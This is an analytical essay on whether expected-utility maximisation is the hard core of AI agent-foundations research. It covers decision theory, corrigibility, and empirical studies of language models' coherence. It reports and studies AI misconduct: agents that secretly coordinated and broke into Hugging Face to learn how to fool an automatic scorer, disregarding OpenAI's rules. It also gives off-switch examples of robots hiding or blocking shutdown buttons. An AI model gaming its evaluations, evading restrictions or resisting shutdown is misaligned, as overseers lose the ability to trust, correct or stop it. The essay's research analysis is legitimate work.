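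Someone else asked whether trained machine-learning systems would be updateless. Garrabrant answered that they probably wouldn't be by the time people lose control of them, but that systems that can inspect and rewrite themselves might quickly become updateless. Omohundro had expected such systems to become expected-utility maximizers, but Garrabrant thought the same kind of argument could lead them away from expected-utility maximization.

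### A theorem about choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves what looks like the opposite of Garrabrant's view. In its model, a retiring leader must pick a successor, who will face one of several menus of lotteries. The leader knows how likely each menu is. Roughly, the leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would choose as the leader would on every menu, the leader appoints that candidate or one who would produce the same overall chances of each outcome.

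In the theorem, a "consequentialist" is an agent whose choice depends only on the options available to it. This is a weak condition. Even an agent that always takes the option whose average payoff is closest to 12 satisfies it. According to the theorem, a consequentialist is reflectively stable exactly when it maximizes expected utility.

For example, suppose a leader with Allais's preferences would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The leader must appoint one of two candidates as successor. There is a 50% chance that the successor will choose between the certain $1 million and the 90% chance of $5 million; otherwise, every option will pay nothing. One candidate would take the million and the other would gamble, so appointing the first gives a 50% chance of $1 million and appointing the second gives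 a 45% chance of $5 million. The leader therefore appoints the second, and the organization will now gamble where the leader would have taken the million.

The theorem and Garrabrant can both be right, because his updateless agent isn't a consequentialist in this sense. Given a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, it pays the predictor but refuses everyone else. Thornley's agent isn't one either, since it takes account of options it has already turned down. The theorem implies that an agent can drop independence and remain stable only if its choices depend on something besides the options now available. Garrabrant accepts this knowingly. He wrote that giving up updating makes everything "very messy and confusing", and that he was choosing reflective stability anyway.

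### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant has also worked on a replacement, which he calls geometric rationality. An ordinary average adds up values after weighting them by probability. A geometric average multiplies them:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ,

where pᵢ is the weight on value xᵢ. If the values are the expected utilities of two people with equal weight, this ranks plans in the same order as the product of the two utilities, which is the rule economists know as Nash bargaining.

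In his example, Alice and Bob are a couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, but Bob might be offered a job he badly wants in California. The numbers below are only illustrative. California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston with probability 3/4, otherwise Atlanta | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
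| California with probability 1/2, otherwise Boston | 2 | 6.5 | 13 |
| California with probability 1/2, otherwise Atlanta | 3 | 5.5 | 16.5 |

The couple choose Boston over Atlanta. But when Bob has an even chance of getting the California job, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already has a good chance of getting his way. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between them. The couple also prefer a weighted lottery between the cities to either city. No expected-utility maximizer can have this preference, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the two cities' utilities and can't exceed the higher one.

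The plan works only if they stick to it. If the lottery picks Atlanta and they compare the cities again, Boston wins 6 to 4 and Bob will want to redraw. A couple with these preferences therefore has to be updateless.

A critic suggested that Alice and Bob should maximize the sum of their utilities and let the winner compensate the loser. Garrabrant accepted this for cases where people can freely transfer utility at a known rate, but said he had picked a large decision so that compensation wouldn't obviously be possible. A tougher objection is that a couple isn't an agent. Garrabrant responded by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, since Bob may have conflicting parts too.

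### Planning for the worst case

Soares had met another alternative years before and rejected it. In *Knightian uncertainty*, a series of posts, he describes an argument with someone he calls Sir Percy, who believed that people sometimes can't assign a single probability to an event. Percy knows that a certain coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. He can pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1.10 if it lands heads, or the same for tails. At the worst probability in his range, each bet has an average value of

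0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −$0.06,

so he turns both down. He will accept the two together, because they cost $1 and return $1.10 for certain. As with the agent that wouldn't trade at prices between 40p and 60p, no single probability fits this behaviour.

Percy was maximizing the minimum expected utility over all the probabilities he couldn't rule out. Soares answered that expected-utility theory already covered this behavior. His example was a paranoid agent who believes that nature picks the coin's bias after seeing which bet the agent takes. This agent maximizes expected utility by refusing each bet on its own and accepting the two together.

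In a later post in *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares attacked the rule itself. Percy has one of two boxes, each with drawers A and B, but doesn't know which box it is. Drawer B pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Drawer A in the first box loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but a rare prize gives it a better average than drawer B. Following the rule, Percy assumes he has the first box, which is the worse one, and opens drawer A because its average there is higher. If he does have that box, the supposedly cautious rule has given him a 99% chance of losing $1,000.

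Soares also imagined a finished tennis match between a very strong player and a very weak one. Percy can't tell which is which, and he thinks his probability that either player won should be 0 or 1. He would refuse to bet on the player of his choice even at odds of a billion to one. Percy could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whom to bet on, which gives him an even chance of winning whoever won the match. But that solution doesn't work in the game of drawers. Soares thought cautious people should express their caution in their utilities, by counting a ruinous loss as very bad. He wrote, "But throughout it all, I'll be maximizing expected utility".

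When Percy's preferences seemed to contradict expected utility, Soares first changed the assumptions about what Percy believed and then those about what Percy valued. Lakatos expected defenders of a hard core to behave this way. Soares also had good arguments, but a Newtonian defending a hard core could have had them too, so they don't show that he treated expected utility as open to revision.

Vanessa Kosoy later made a close relative of Percy's rule central to her own research. In infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, the simplest agents choose the policy π that achieves

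max over π of min over e in E of 𝔼[U | π, e],

where E is a set of environments and 𝔼[U | π, e] is the expected utility of following π in environment e. She wanted this for a reason that had little to do with caution. The real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent can compute, so the truth won't be among the hypotheses it considers. A set can express partial knowledge. For instance, E might contain every environment in which the traffic lights follow a certain pattern, however the drivers behave. The rule then guarantees a level of performance in all of them, including the real one. Soares's drawers are a good objection to the rule as a recipe for caution, but a much weaker one to using it for such guarantees.

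Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists expected utility as a "nonproblem". As in her reply to Thornley, she relies less on the coherence theorems than on the work expected utility supports, such as control theory and the theory of reinforcement learning. She gives little weight to evidence that humans are irrational, because people who learn about their own irrational behaviour tend to change it. She thinks a productive critic would offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that needs one, and she recommends that researchers "press forward" until then.

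Kosoy names infra-Bayesianism, Nash bargaining and quantilization (picking at random from the best options) as departures from expected utility that have proved useful, and notes that all three came out of work on particular problems. She adds that mathematicians can recast each of them in von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms. Infra-Bayesianism becomes a game against an opponent called Murphy, who always picks the environment that is worst for the agent. Murphy is the same opponent as Soares's malicious nature. Soares had used the translation to argue that Percy had no reason to leave expected utility, but Kosoy uses it to show that very little is lost by leaving.

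The translation has more content than the utility function for a twitching robot, because Murphy can choose only from E. But the agent in the game maximizes expected utility against an opponent who may not exist. The two theories give different forecasts of how a machine will bet on an actual coin.

### Beliefs about theorems and values without worlds

Logical induction alters a different part of the theory. Under the classical Dutch book argument, a reasoner must give probability 1 to every provable mathematical statement. Otherwise, someone who knows the proof can buy a contract on the statement from the reasoner for less than the dollar it is certain to pay. No finite machine can meet this standard, because it would have to know every theorem in advance.

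MIRI's researchers therefore weakened the requirement. The logical induction criterion protects the reasoner only from traders with practical strategies, meaning those whose trades can be calculated in polynomial time. The reasoner may lose money on a theorem for years, provided that it eventually learns. The criterion is a milder form of the money-pump condition, and it applies only to beliefs.

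Kosoy finds this insufficient for a theory of agents. The guarantees cover what the reasoner believes, not how well it achieves its goals, and they hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes. One researcher in the field also doubted that anybody could weaken the Dutch book for decisions as had been done for beliefs. It had worked for beliefs because logical uncertainty is ordinary probability with limited computing power, but an embedded agent's decision problem differs from ordinary expected utility in more than computing power.

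In 2020, Abram Demski criticized a common picture in which an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and a computable function assigns each configuration a utility. An embedded agent can't represent even one such configuration. Requiring the function to be computable is also a problem. Suppose a machine's goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some point in an endless universe. Its utility should be 1 if this ever happens and 0 if it never does. But no program that reads through the history of the universe can arrive at 0, because however far it has read, somebody might still press the button later.

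Demski preferred the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent values propositions directly. If A and B can't both be true,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

A machine can value "somebody presses the button this year" and "somebody presses it later" without ever describing a whole universe, as long as the value it gives to "somebody presses the button at some point" is the probability-weighted average of the two. Demski described this view as conservative and still close to Bayesian expected-utility theory.

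The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected-utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. Demski revised the utility function, logical induction changes the probability function, and Garrabrant revised the norm. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability function with a set, so it needs a new norm too. These revisions would not surprise decision theorists, since the encyclopedia describes rival theories that philosophers and economists have built for agents with incommensurable goods or imprecise probabilities. If expected utility is the hard core of agent foundations, researchers in the field have been unusually willing to borrow from its rivals.

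### The 2014 problems without expected utility

Soares and Fallenstein arrived at many of their problems by trying to complete the procedure for maximizing expected utility. Which of those problems would remain if everyone abandoned it?

| Problem | Role of expected utility | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Each possible world gets a probability and a score | Nearly everything. An agent inside its world needs hypotheses that contain the agent, however it makes choices. |
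| Decision theory | The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility | The main puzzle, which is what would happen if the agent acted differently. It still needs some way to rank the results. |
| Logical uncertainty | None in the problem itself | Everything |
| Vingean reflection | The agent approves a successor that it expects to score well | The question of how to trust a smarter agent. "Trust" would need a new definition. |
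| Error tolerance | Shutdown lowers expected utility, so the agent resists it | The danger, for any agent that plans towards a goal. The exact results would need new proofs. |
| Value specification | The programmers have to supply or teach a utility function | The question of what people want, but the answer might take another form |

Most of the problems in the table would remain if researchers gave up expected utility, though the table makes the rival view look slightly stronger than it is. A problem can outlast the theory that led people to notice it, as the problem of Mercury's orbit did, but researchers may then lose the tools that made it tractable.

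Work on value specification shows how useful those tools are. If a robot values whichever drink it learns its owner wants, and finds tea easier to make than coffee, it gains by nudging the owner towards tea. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) is about how to stop agents from manipulating how they acquire values. Armstrong solved the problem fully for agents that represent their uncertainty as probabilities over utility functions, but noted that this representation may be too restrictive for agents in general. A researcher who stopped using utility functions would still face the problem and would need to find another solution.

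Another participant gave DragonGod the most practical reason to keep expected-utility maximizers. The participant agreed it was fair to call them unrealistic, but said that a broader class of agents has fewer fixed properties to reason from, which may make alignment harder.

### The off switch

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its programmers correct it and switch it off. MIRI proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, according to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first paper on the subject, published in 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and gave it two utility functions. U_N rewards its normal work, and U_S rewards shutting down. U_S applies if somebody presses a button, and U_N applies otherwise.

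Suppose a factory robot expects a utility of 10 from a normal day and 1 from shutting down on request. It does better if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to hide it. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, the robot has a reason to press the button itself. Armstrong's remedy was to add a correction that makes the two cases equal:

θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

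which is 9 in the first version. If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, the robot's expected utility is now

(1 − p) E[U_N | no press] + p (E[U_S | press] + θ) = E[U_N | no press].

The robot's expected utility no longer depends on p, the probability that someone presses the button, so the robot no longer gains by preventing a press. Unfortunately, it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't spend anything to keep the button connected, and it has no reason to give buttons to any robots it builds. The 2015 paper left this problem open.

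Elliott Thornley argued that the difficulty is more general. He proved theorems about agents with complete preferences. Given two futures with different shutdown times, such an agent either prefers one or values both equally. It will try to influence the shutdown button unless it values them exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either future makes it prefer that one. So he proposed training agents to have preferential gaps between futures with different shutdown times, while keeping ordinary preferences between futures with the same shutdown time.

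The table shows how this would work for a robot that makes paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on blocking its button.

| | Paperclips if shut down at noon | Paperclips if shut down at midnight | Chance of a noon shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Block the button | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

A robot that maximizes expected paperclips will block its shutdown button. Thornley's robot has preferences only between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, so it compares one noon shutdown with another, and one midnight shutdown with another. If it blocks the button, it makes one fewer paperclip whether it shuts down at noon or at midnight, so it leaves the button alone. Between a noon shutdown and a midnight shutdown it has a preferential gap, which means that it prefers neither and still prefers neither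 when one of them is slightly improved.

Thornley kept more of expected utility than this suggests. In 2025 he proved that agents of this kind, under some further conditions, maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. Ignoring those probabilities makes the agents safe to switch off, but it has the same drawback as Armstrong's correction, because agents that won't spend resources to postpone shutdown also won't spend them to keep their off switches working.

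Soares's objection to incomplete preferences matters more here than in the pizza example. *Why Not Subagents?* reports his argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by modifying themselves or making binding commitments. If a paperclip robot did this, it would end up with complete preferences about when to shut down, and Thornley's theorems would apply to it. Nobody has shown how strong this tendency is, so the proposal depends on whether training can keep preferences incomplete in an agent that can modify itself.

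Other critics questioned how much a solution would achieve. One pointed out that a powerful agent with gaps in its preferences will probably still get what it wants, which may not be what people want. The same critic thought the shutdown problem was always meant to illustrate that a preference anyone can put into words is surprisingly hard to write down in the usual frameworks for describing agents. If so, Thornley's proposal is a substantial result, because he made the preference easier to write down by changing the framework.

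In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley suggested that AI safety researchers had overlooked incomplete preferences because they accepted the coherence arguments, which made agents with such preferences look like a dead end. If he is right, this is the strongest evidence that expected utility worked as a hard core. Researchers spent years adjusting correction terms inside the utility function without revising the completeness assumption, much as astronomers revised the list of planets to preserve Newton's laws.

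An exchange about the 2015 paper only partly fits this history. Jan Kulveit and another critic objected that the paper's assumptions about rational agents were too strong. Someone replied, "this is the best theory we've got, and this theory says we're screwed", and one of the critics agreed that there was no better theory. People who talk like this are keeping a theory because they have no alternative, which Lakatos thought scientists were right to do, but they aren't refusing to consider one. By 2025, MIRI's explanation of why an AI would resist being switched off was that shutdown makes it much less likely to achieve its goals, an argument that doesn't require the VNM axioms.

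### A revised belt or a different core

On one reading of this history, expected utility is the core, and researchers have changed other assumptions to protect it. Demski replaced complete worlds with propositions but still calculated utility as a probability-weighted average. Kosoy replaced a single environment with a set of environments and pointed out that the result is still a game between utility maximizers. Thornley's robot also maximizes expected utility once the shutdown times are set aside. Newton's followers similarly revised their picture of the solar system while keeping his laws.

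Garrabrant doesn't fit the view that expected utility is the hard core, because he gave up the independence axiom. Without it, an agent has a ranking of lotteries but no expected utility. If expected utility were the core, giving up independence would have put him outside the programme, but nobody in the discussion treated him as having left. One participant, who had taken updateless decision theory to be expected-utility maximization over policies, urged him to make the point more prominently because it would matter to so many people. Garrabrant went on using the same problems and the same mathematics, and half of the "embedded agency" agenda is his.

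The other reading, that expected utility was never the core, explains the record better, at least for the past decade. The earlier years are less clear, because Soares's reply to Sir Percy and the long neglect of incomplete preferences both suggest that researchers were once more committed to expected utility. Lakatos writes in a footnote that cores form slowly, by trial and error, so researchers in a young programme could try out a candidate core and then drop it.

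These researchers do protect reflective stability, the requirement that an ideal agent shouldn't want to rewrite the way it decides. People who disagree about whether ideal agents maximize expected utility mostly agree on this. Garrabrant kept reflective stability when it clashed with updating, and accepted years of confusion as a result. The contributors who defend utility functions against him also appeal to reflective stability. One of them complained that people who prefer to describe values as heuristics or subagents seem to have stopped caring about it, and that a utility function is the only known form of values that an agent would want to preserve. Soares argues against incomplete preferences on the grounds that they wouldn't last. The theorem about retiring leaders takes stability as an axiom.

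This may be too tidy, since it relies on a handful of people and often on their forum comments. Kosoy's agenda would also work without much emphasis on stability, although she counts it a success that infra-Bayesian agents can update their beliefs without abandoning their earlier plans. Stability alone also may not narrow the options to one theory. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* raises the question of whether minds might grow into stable forms other than expected-utility maximizers, and adds in a footnote that those forms might also kill us once they were powerful enough. In a related exchange, one participant expected researchers to find an elegant replacement for the VNM theory, while another thought several structures might be equally good.

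Another participant in these debates contrasted expected utility with Newton's law of gravitation. Physicists can calculate where Newton's law breaks down, so engineers can safely use it elsewhere. No comparable rule exists for utility maximization, and humans, other intelligent animals and language models all routinely depart from it. A researcher who keeps expected utility as an approximation therefore can't yet say how large the error is.

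## What trained AI systems show about coherence

Researchers can estimate that error by recording the choices of trained AI systems and comparing them with the theory. In 2021 Yudkowsky counted only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and everybody already knew how those had turned out. Language models and the agents built from them are new cases.

Each candidate for the hard core of agent foundations needs different evidence.

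| Candidate core | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will maximize expected utility | More capable systems obey the VNM axioms more closely, with utilities that somebody fixed in advance | Systems become very capable and go on violating the axioms |
| Strong optimization is dangerous unless its target is right | Systems with a slightly wrong target get past the obstacles people put in their way, and do so more often as they improve | Very capable systems fail only in scattered, harmless ways |
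| Nobody can align a powerful agent without a theory of agency | Methods found by trial and error stop working on stronger systems | People align very powerful systems without such a theory |

The claim about theory is the hardest to test, since nobody can be sure that a method works on a very powerful system before one exists.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts

When Ngo asked what expected-utility theory had predicted in advance, Yudkowsky compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that this prediction is evidence for the theory even though everyone already knows people enjoy sex, because no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead. Ngo agreed that known facts count as evidence. But he said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already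 have, and that making falsifiable predictions is about the only reliable protection against this.

In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems would give weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events, and would multiply these weights when dividing limited resources between conflicting plans. This is the formula for expected utility, although he added "by default, usually, roughly". As an everyday example, he said that people who want money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it.

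The argument continued in public comments, which Rob Bensinger quoted at the start of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating probability theory like Newton's law of gravitation, which led to the discovery of Neptune. He compared it instead to calculus, which nobody judges by whether it led to the discovery of a planet. He thought the proper question was how we know that a real system will end up close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He cared about novel predictions because they help distinguish crisp concepts from "evocative metaphors".

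Yudkowsky's distinction protects von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem but not his forecast about trained networks, which is as empirical as a forecast about planets.

Experiments could provide evidence about another difference Shah saw between his view and Yudkowsky's. Shah expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a collection of such rules to real planning.

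Someone else in the public debate made the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, because its surroundings sometimes contain plenty of one and sometimes plenty of the other. Running both processes at once wastes energy, so the bacterium should suppress one of them. Biochemists already knew that cells regulate opposing processes in this way, so the prediction was less novel than it sounded. According to a related comment, when such a prediction fails, researchers should look for a modelling assumption that is false but not central to the theory, and if they can't find one, that is a big strike against the theory. Le Verrier followed the same procedure when he looked for another planet.

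### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences that a utility function can describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose the most informative ones.

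Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences less than 1% of the time in the largest models. The utilities they fitted also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. The improvement was fairly steady, which looks more like Shah's gradual picture than a sudden change,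 though choosing between two sentences is not the same as planning.

The results on lotteries are closest to Yudkowsky's forecast. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model gave to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, whether the odds were stated or the models had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

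Other results fit the theory less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as revealing a hidden value, but the model could equally be giving inconsistent answers to two ways of asking.

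Larger models also discounted future money hyperbolically, which can make an agent reverse its preferences as a payment gets closer. For example, a hyperbolic discounter might multiply the value of a payment t months away by 1/(1 + 0.1t).

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,500 in 6 months | 1,000 | 938 | The earlier payment |
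| $1,000 in 24 months or $1,500 in 30 months | 294 | 375 | The later payment |

The agent in the second row will change its mind once the two years have passed. A trader could charge it a penny to switch to the later payment and another to switch back, as in Yudkowsky's money pump for Allais's preferences. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never reverses. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models grew, the hyperbolic formula fitted better and the fixed percentage fitted worse. They didn't test for reversals, because they only compared $1,000 now with later payments. But if models used the same formula at later dates, they would be becoming less coherent in this respect as they grew.

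### "Always pick A"

Critics soon pointed out that models sometimes choose an option by its letter rather than its outcome. A thread on X showed several cases in which the order of the options affected the answer more than the options themselves. One reader concluded that the preferences were at best weak and at worst completely dominated by other tendencies.

Mazeika and colleagues replied that their method allows for this. They average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent. They argued that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much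 more accurate across a wide range of models.

This is a good answer to the charge that the models have no preferences, but it doesn't establish indifference. If GPT-4o valued the car and $3,000 equally, adding a dollar should make it choose the money. If it keeps answering "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it has a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the egg and the wedding album. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two cases, and averaging records both as 50–50. The models also couldn't decline to choose. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that large models' preferences are transitive, but much weaker evidence that they satisfy completeness, the axiom Thornley disputes.

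On the whole, the experiment supports the predictive claim about expected utility, but not the usual explanation for it. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected coherence because incoherent agents lose things they value, but a model that gives circular answers to a questionnaire loses nothing. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because their training text overlaps. Models might also pick up a consistent ranking from that text, even if nothing had exploited their inconsistencies.

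The experiment provides little evidence about strong optimization, since answering "A" or "B" doesn't steer anything. Larger models gave lower ratings to outcomes in which their own preferences would change, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show present models resisting such changes. On deconfusion, the difference between a preference gap and indifference shows that theory can change how we should interpret data, but not that people need a complete theory.

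### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed nearly the opposite trend. In his "hot mess theory of intelligence", smarter entities tend to behave less coherently, because pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint that becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. He had one group of people rank AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another rank them by coherence. Those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

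A thermostat can rate as more coherent than Google in such a survey. One critic thought this was mostly because the thermostat's goal is simple. Google could have hundreds of goals and still pursue them efficiently. The simplicity of an entity's goals is separate from whether its parts work against one another, which is closer to what a money pump tests.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

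error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". One of their tasks was repairing software, with automatic tests to check the result. The table applies their measure to three imaginary programmers whose code has to pass two tests.

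| Programmer | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Seldom fails | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The programmer who seldom fails is the best of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends only on the kind of mistakes a programmer makes, not on how many.

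Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder problem, so they also split the attempts at each problem into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

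Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers inferred that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

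Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that a small network that misses its target lacks ability, which is different from having a wrong goal. He also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error would count as incoherent, but it would hardly ever make a mistake, so he saw no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing goals that harm people. One of the researchers replied that the incoherence measure concerns what happens when a model fails, and that scattered failures are safer because they don't add up to a plan. The researchers admitted to overstating some implications and revised their blog post.

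The result on reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can lead to more. If so, longer attempts would give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Error-incoherence also has almost no connection with the VNM axioms. The agent with circular tastes in fruit makes the same losing trades every time, so its variance is zero and it counts as perfectly coherent. An ideal player of rock–paper–scissors must randomize its moves, which one critic noted could count as noise under this measure. The results of Hägele and colleagues therefore don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues and have little bearing on the claim about expected utility.

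Trained AI systems provide some evidence against the claim about strong optimization. A participant in the discussion of RobertM's critique argued that if AI systems become generally capable before they acquire the right goals, they should fail consistently, because a capable system can achieve the goals it has. Scattered failures would then be weak evidence that capability isn't arriving before the right goals. RobertM answered that a system hiding a wrong goal would appear friendly during the measurements, so researchers would see only its ordinary mistakes. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, had already suggested setting coherence aside and asking how much a system influences its surroundings, which is close to the view that strong optimization is the core.

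The dispute also gives some support to the deconfusion view. People used "coherence" for consistent errors, simple goals, efficient trade-offs and long-term planning, and two participants agreed that somebody should distinguish these meanings before drawing conclusions about AI risk.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave some evidence about what AI systems do when they have a task and many ways to act, which questionnaires and exam questions don't show. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the break-in on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about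 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the agents already had a way to work out the answers, whereas she had expected to find them stealing answer keys. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that some agents wanted particular solutions or shared resources, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

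These agents were pursuing an outcome. When they couldn't get a passing score by solving the problem, they spent days looking for other ways to get it. This is strong optimization by Flint's definition, because they kept moving towards the target despite obstacles, including OpenAI's rules. The break-in is the clearest support here for the claim that strong optimization towards a slightly wrong target is dangerous. The evidence is limited, though, because only a small minority of the agents took part, most of the activity came from a single unreleased model, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

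Hägele and colleagues had warned that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve, though they believed that none of their own tasks did this to any meaningful extent. Agents that pursue a score instead of the work it is meant to measure seem to fit that warning.

The break-in doesn't show whether the agents maximize expected utility. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. For example, an agent could give up a 5% chance of passing and, by doing so, raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each.

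| If utility is | Change from the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| The agent's own chance of passing | −0.05 |
| The expected number of agents that pass | 1.00 − 0.05 = +0.95 |

The sacrifice is a mistake under one utility function and an excellent decision under the other. As with Shah's twitching robot, a utility function can be chosen afterwards to fit whatever the agent did. The agents also feared a check that, as the investigators understood it, OpenAI hadn't built, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Their wasted effort doesn't rule out expected-utility maximization, because a maximizer with the same false belief might also have gone after the scorer. A real test would fix the utilities first and then vary the odds, as Allais did with people.

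The incident is little evidence for or against the claim that alignment needs a theory of agency. The investigators learned what motivated the agents without such a theory, by reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. But understanding an attack afterwards is much easier than building agents that won't attempt one.

### Progressive or degenerating?

People who consider agent foundations progressive in Lakatos's sense can point to several successful predictions. In 2007, Omohundro predicted that machines with almost any goal would overcome interference and gather resources, long before anyone could build agents that might do so. In 2021, Yudkowsky described a person who gets around a regulation, and five years later AI agents were trying to get around a scorer. His forecast about weighing outcomes was riskier, because Sohl-Dickstein expected smarter systems to become harder to describe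 by a single goal. The lottery results supported Yudkowsky's forecast.

They can also point to a change in the protective belt. In Omohundro's account, agents become coherent by rewriting themselves. The defender who returned to Shah's post in 2026 instead attributed coherence to training that rewards outcomes. If that explanation is right, agents with more of this training should get around obstacles more often, which experimenters can test.

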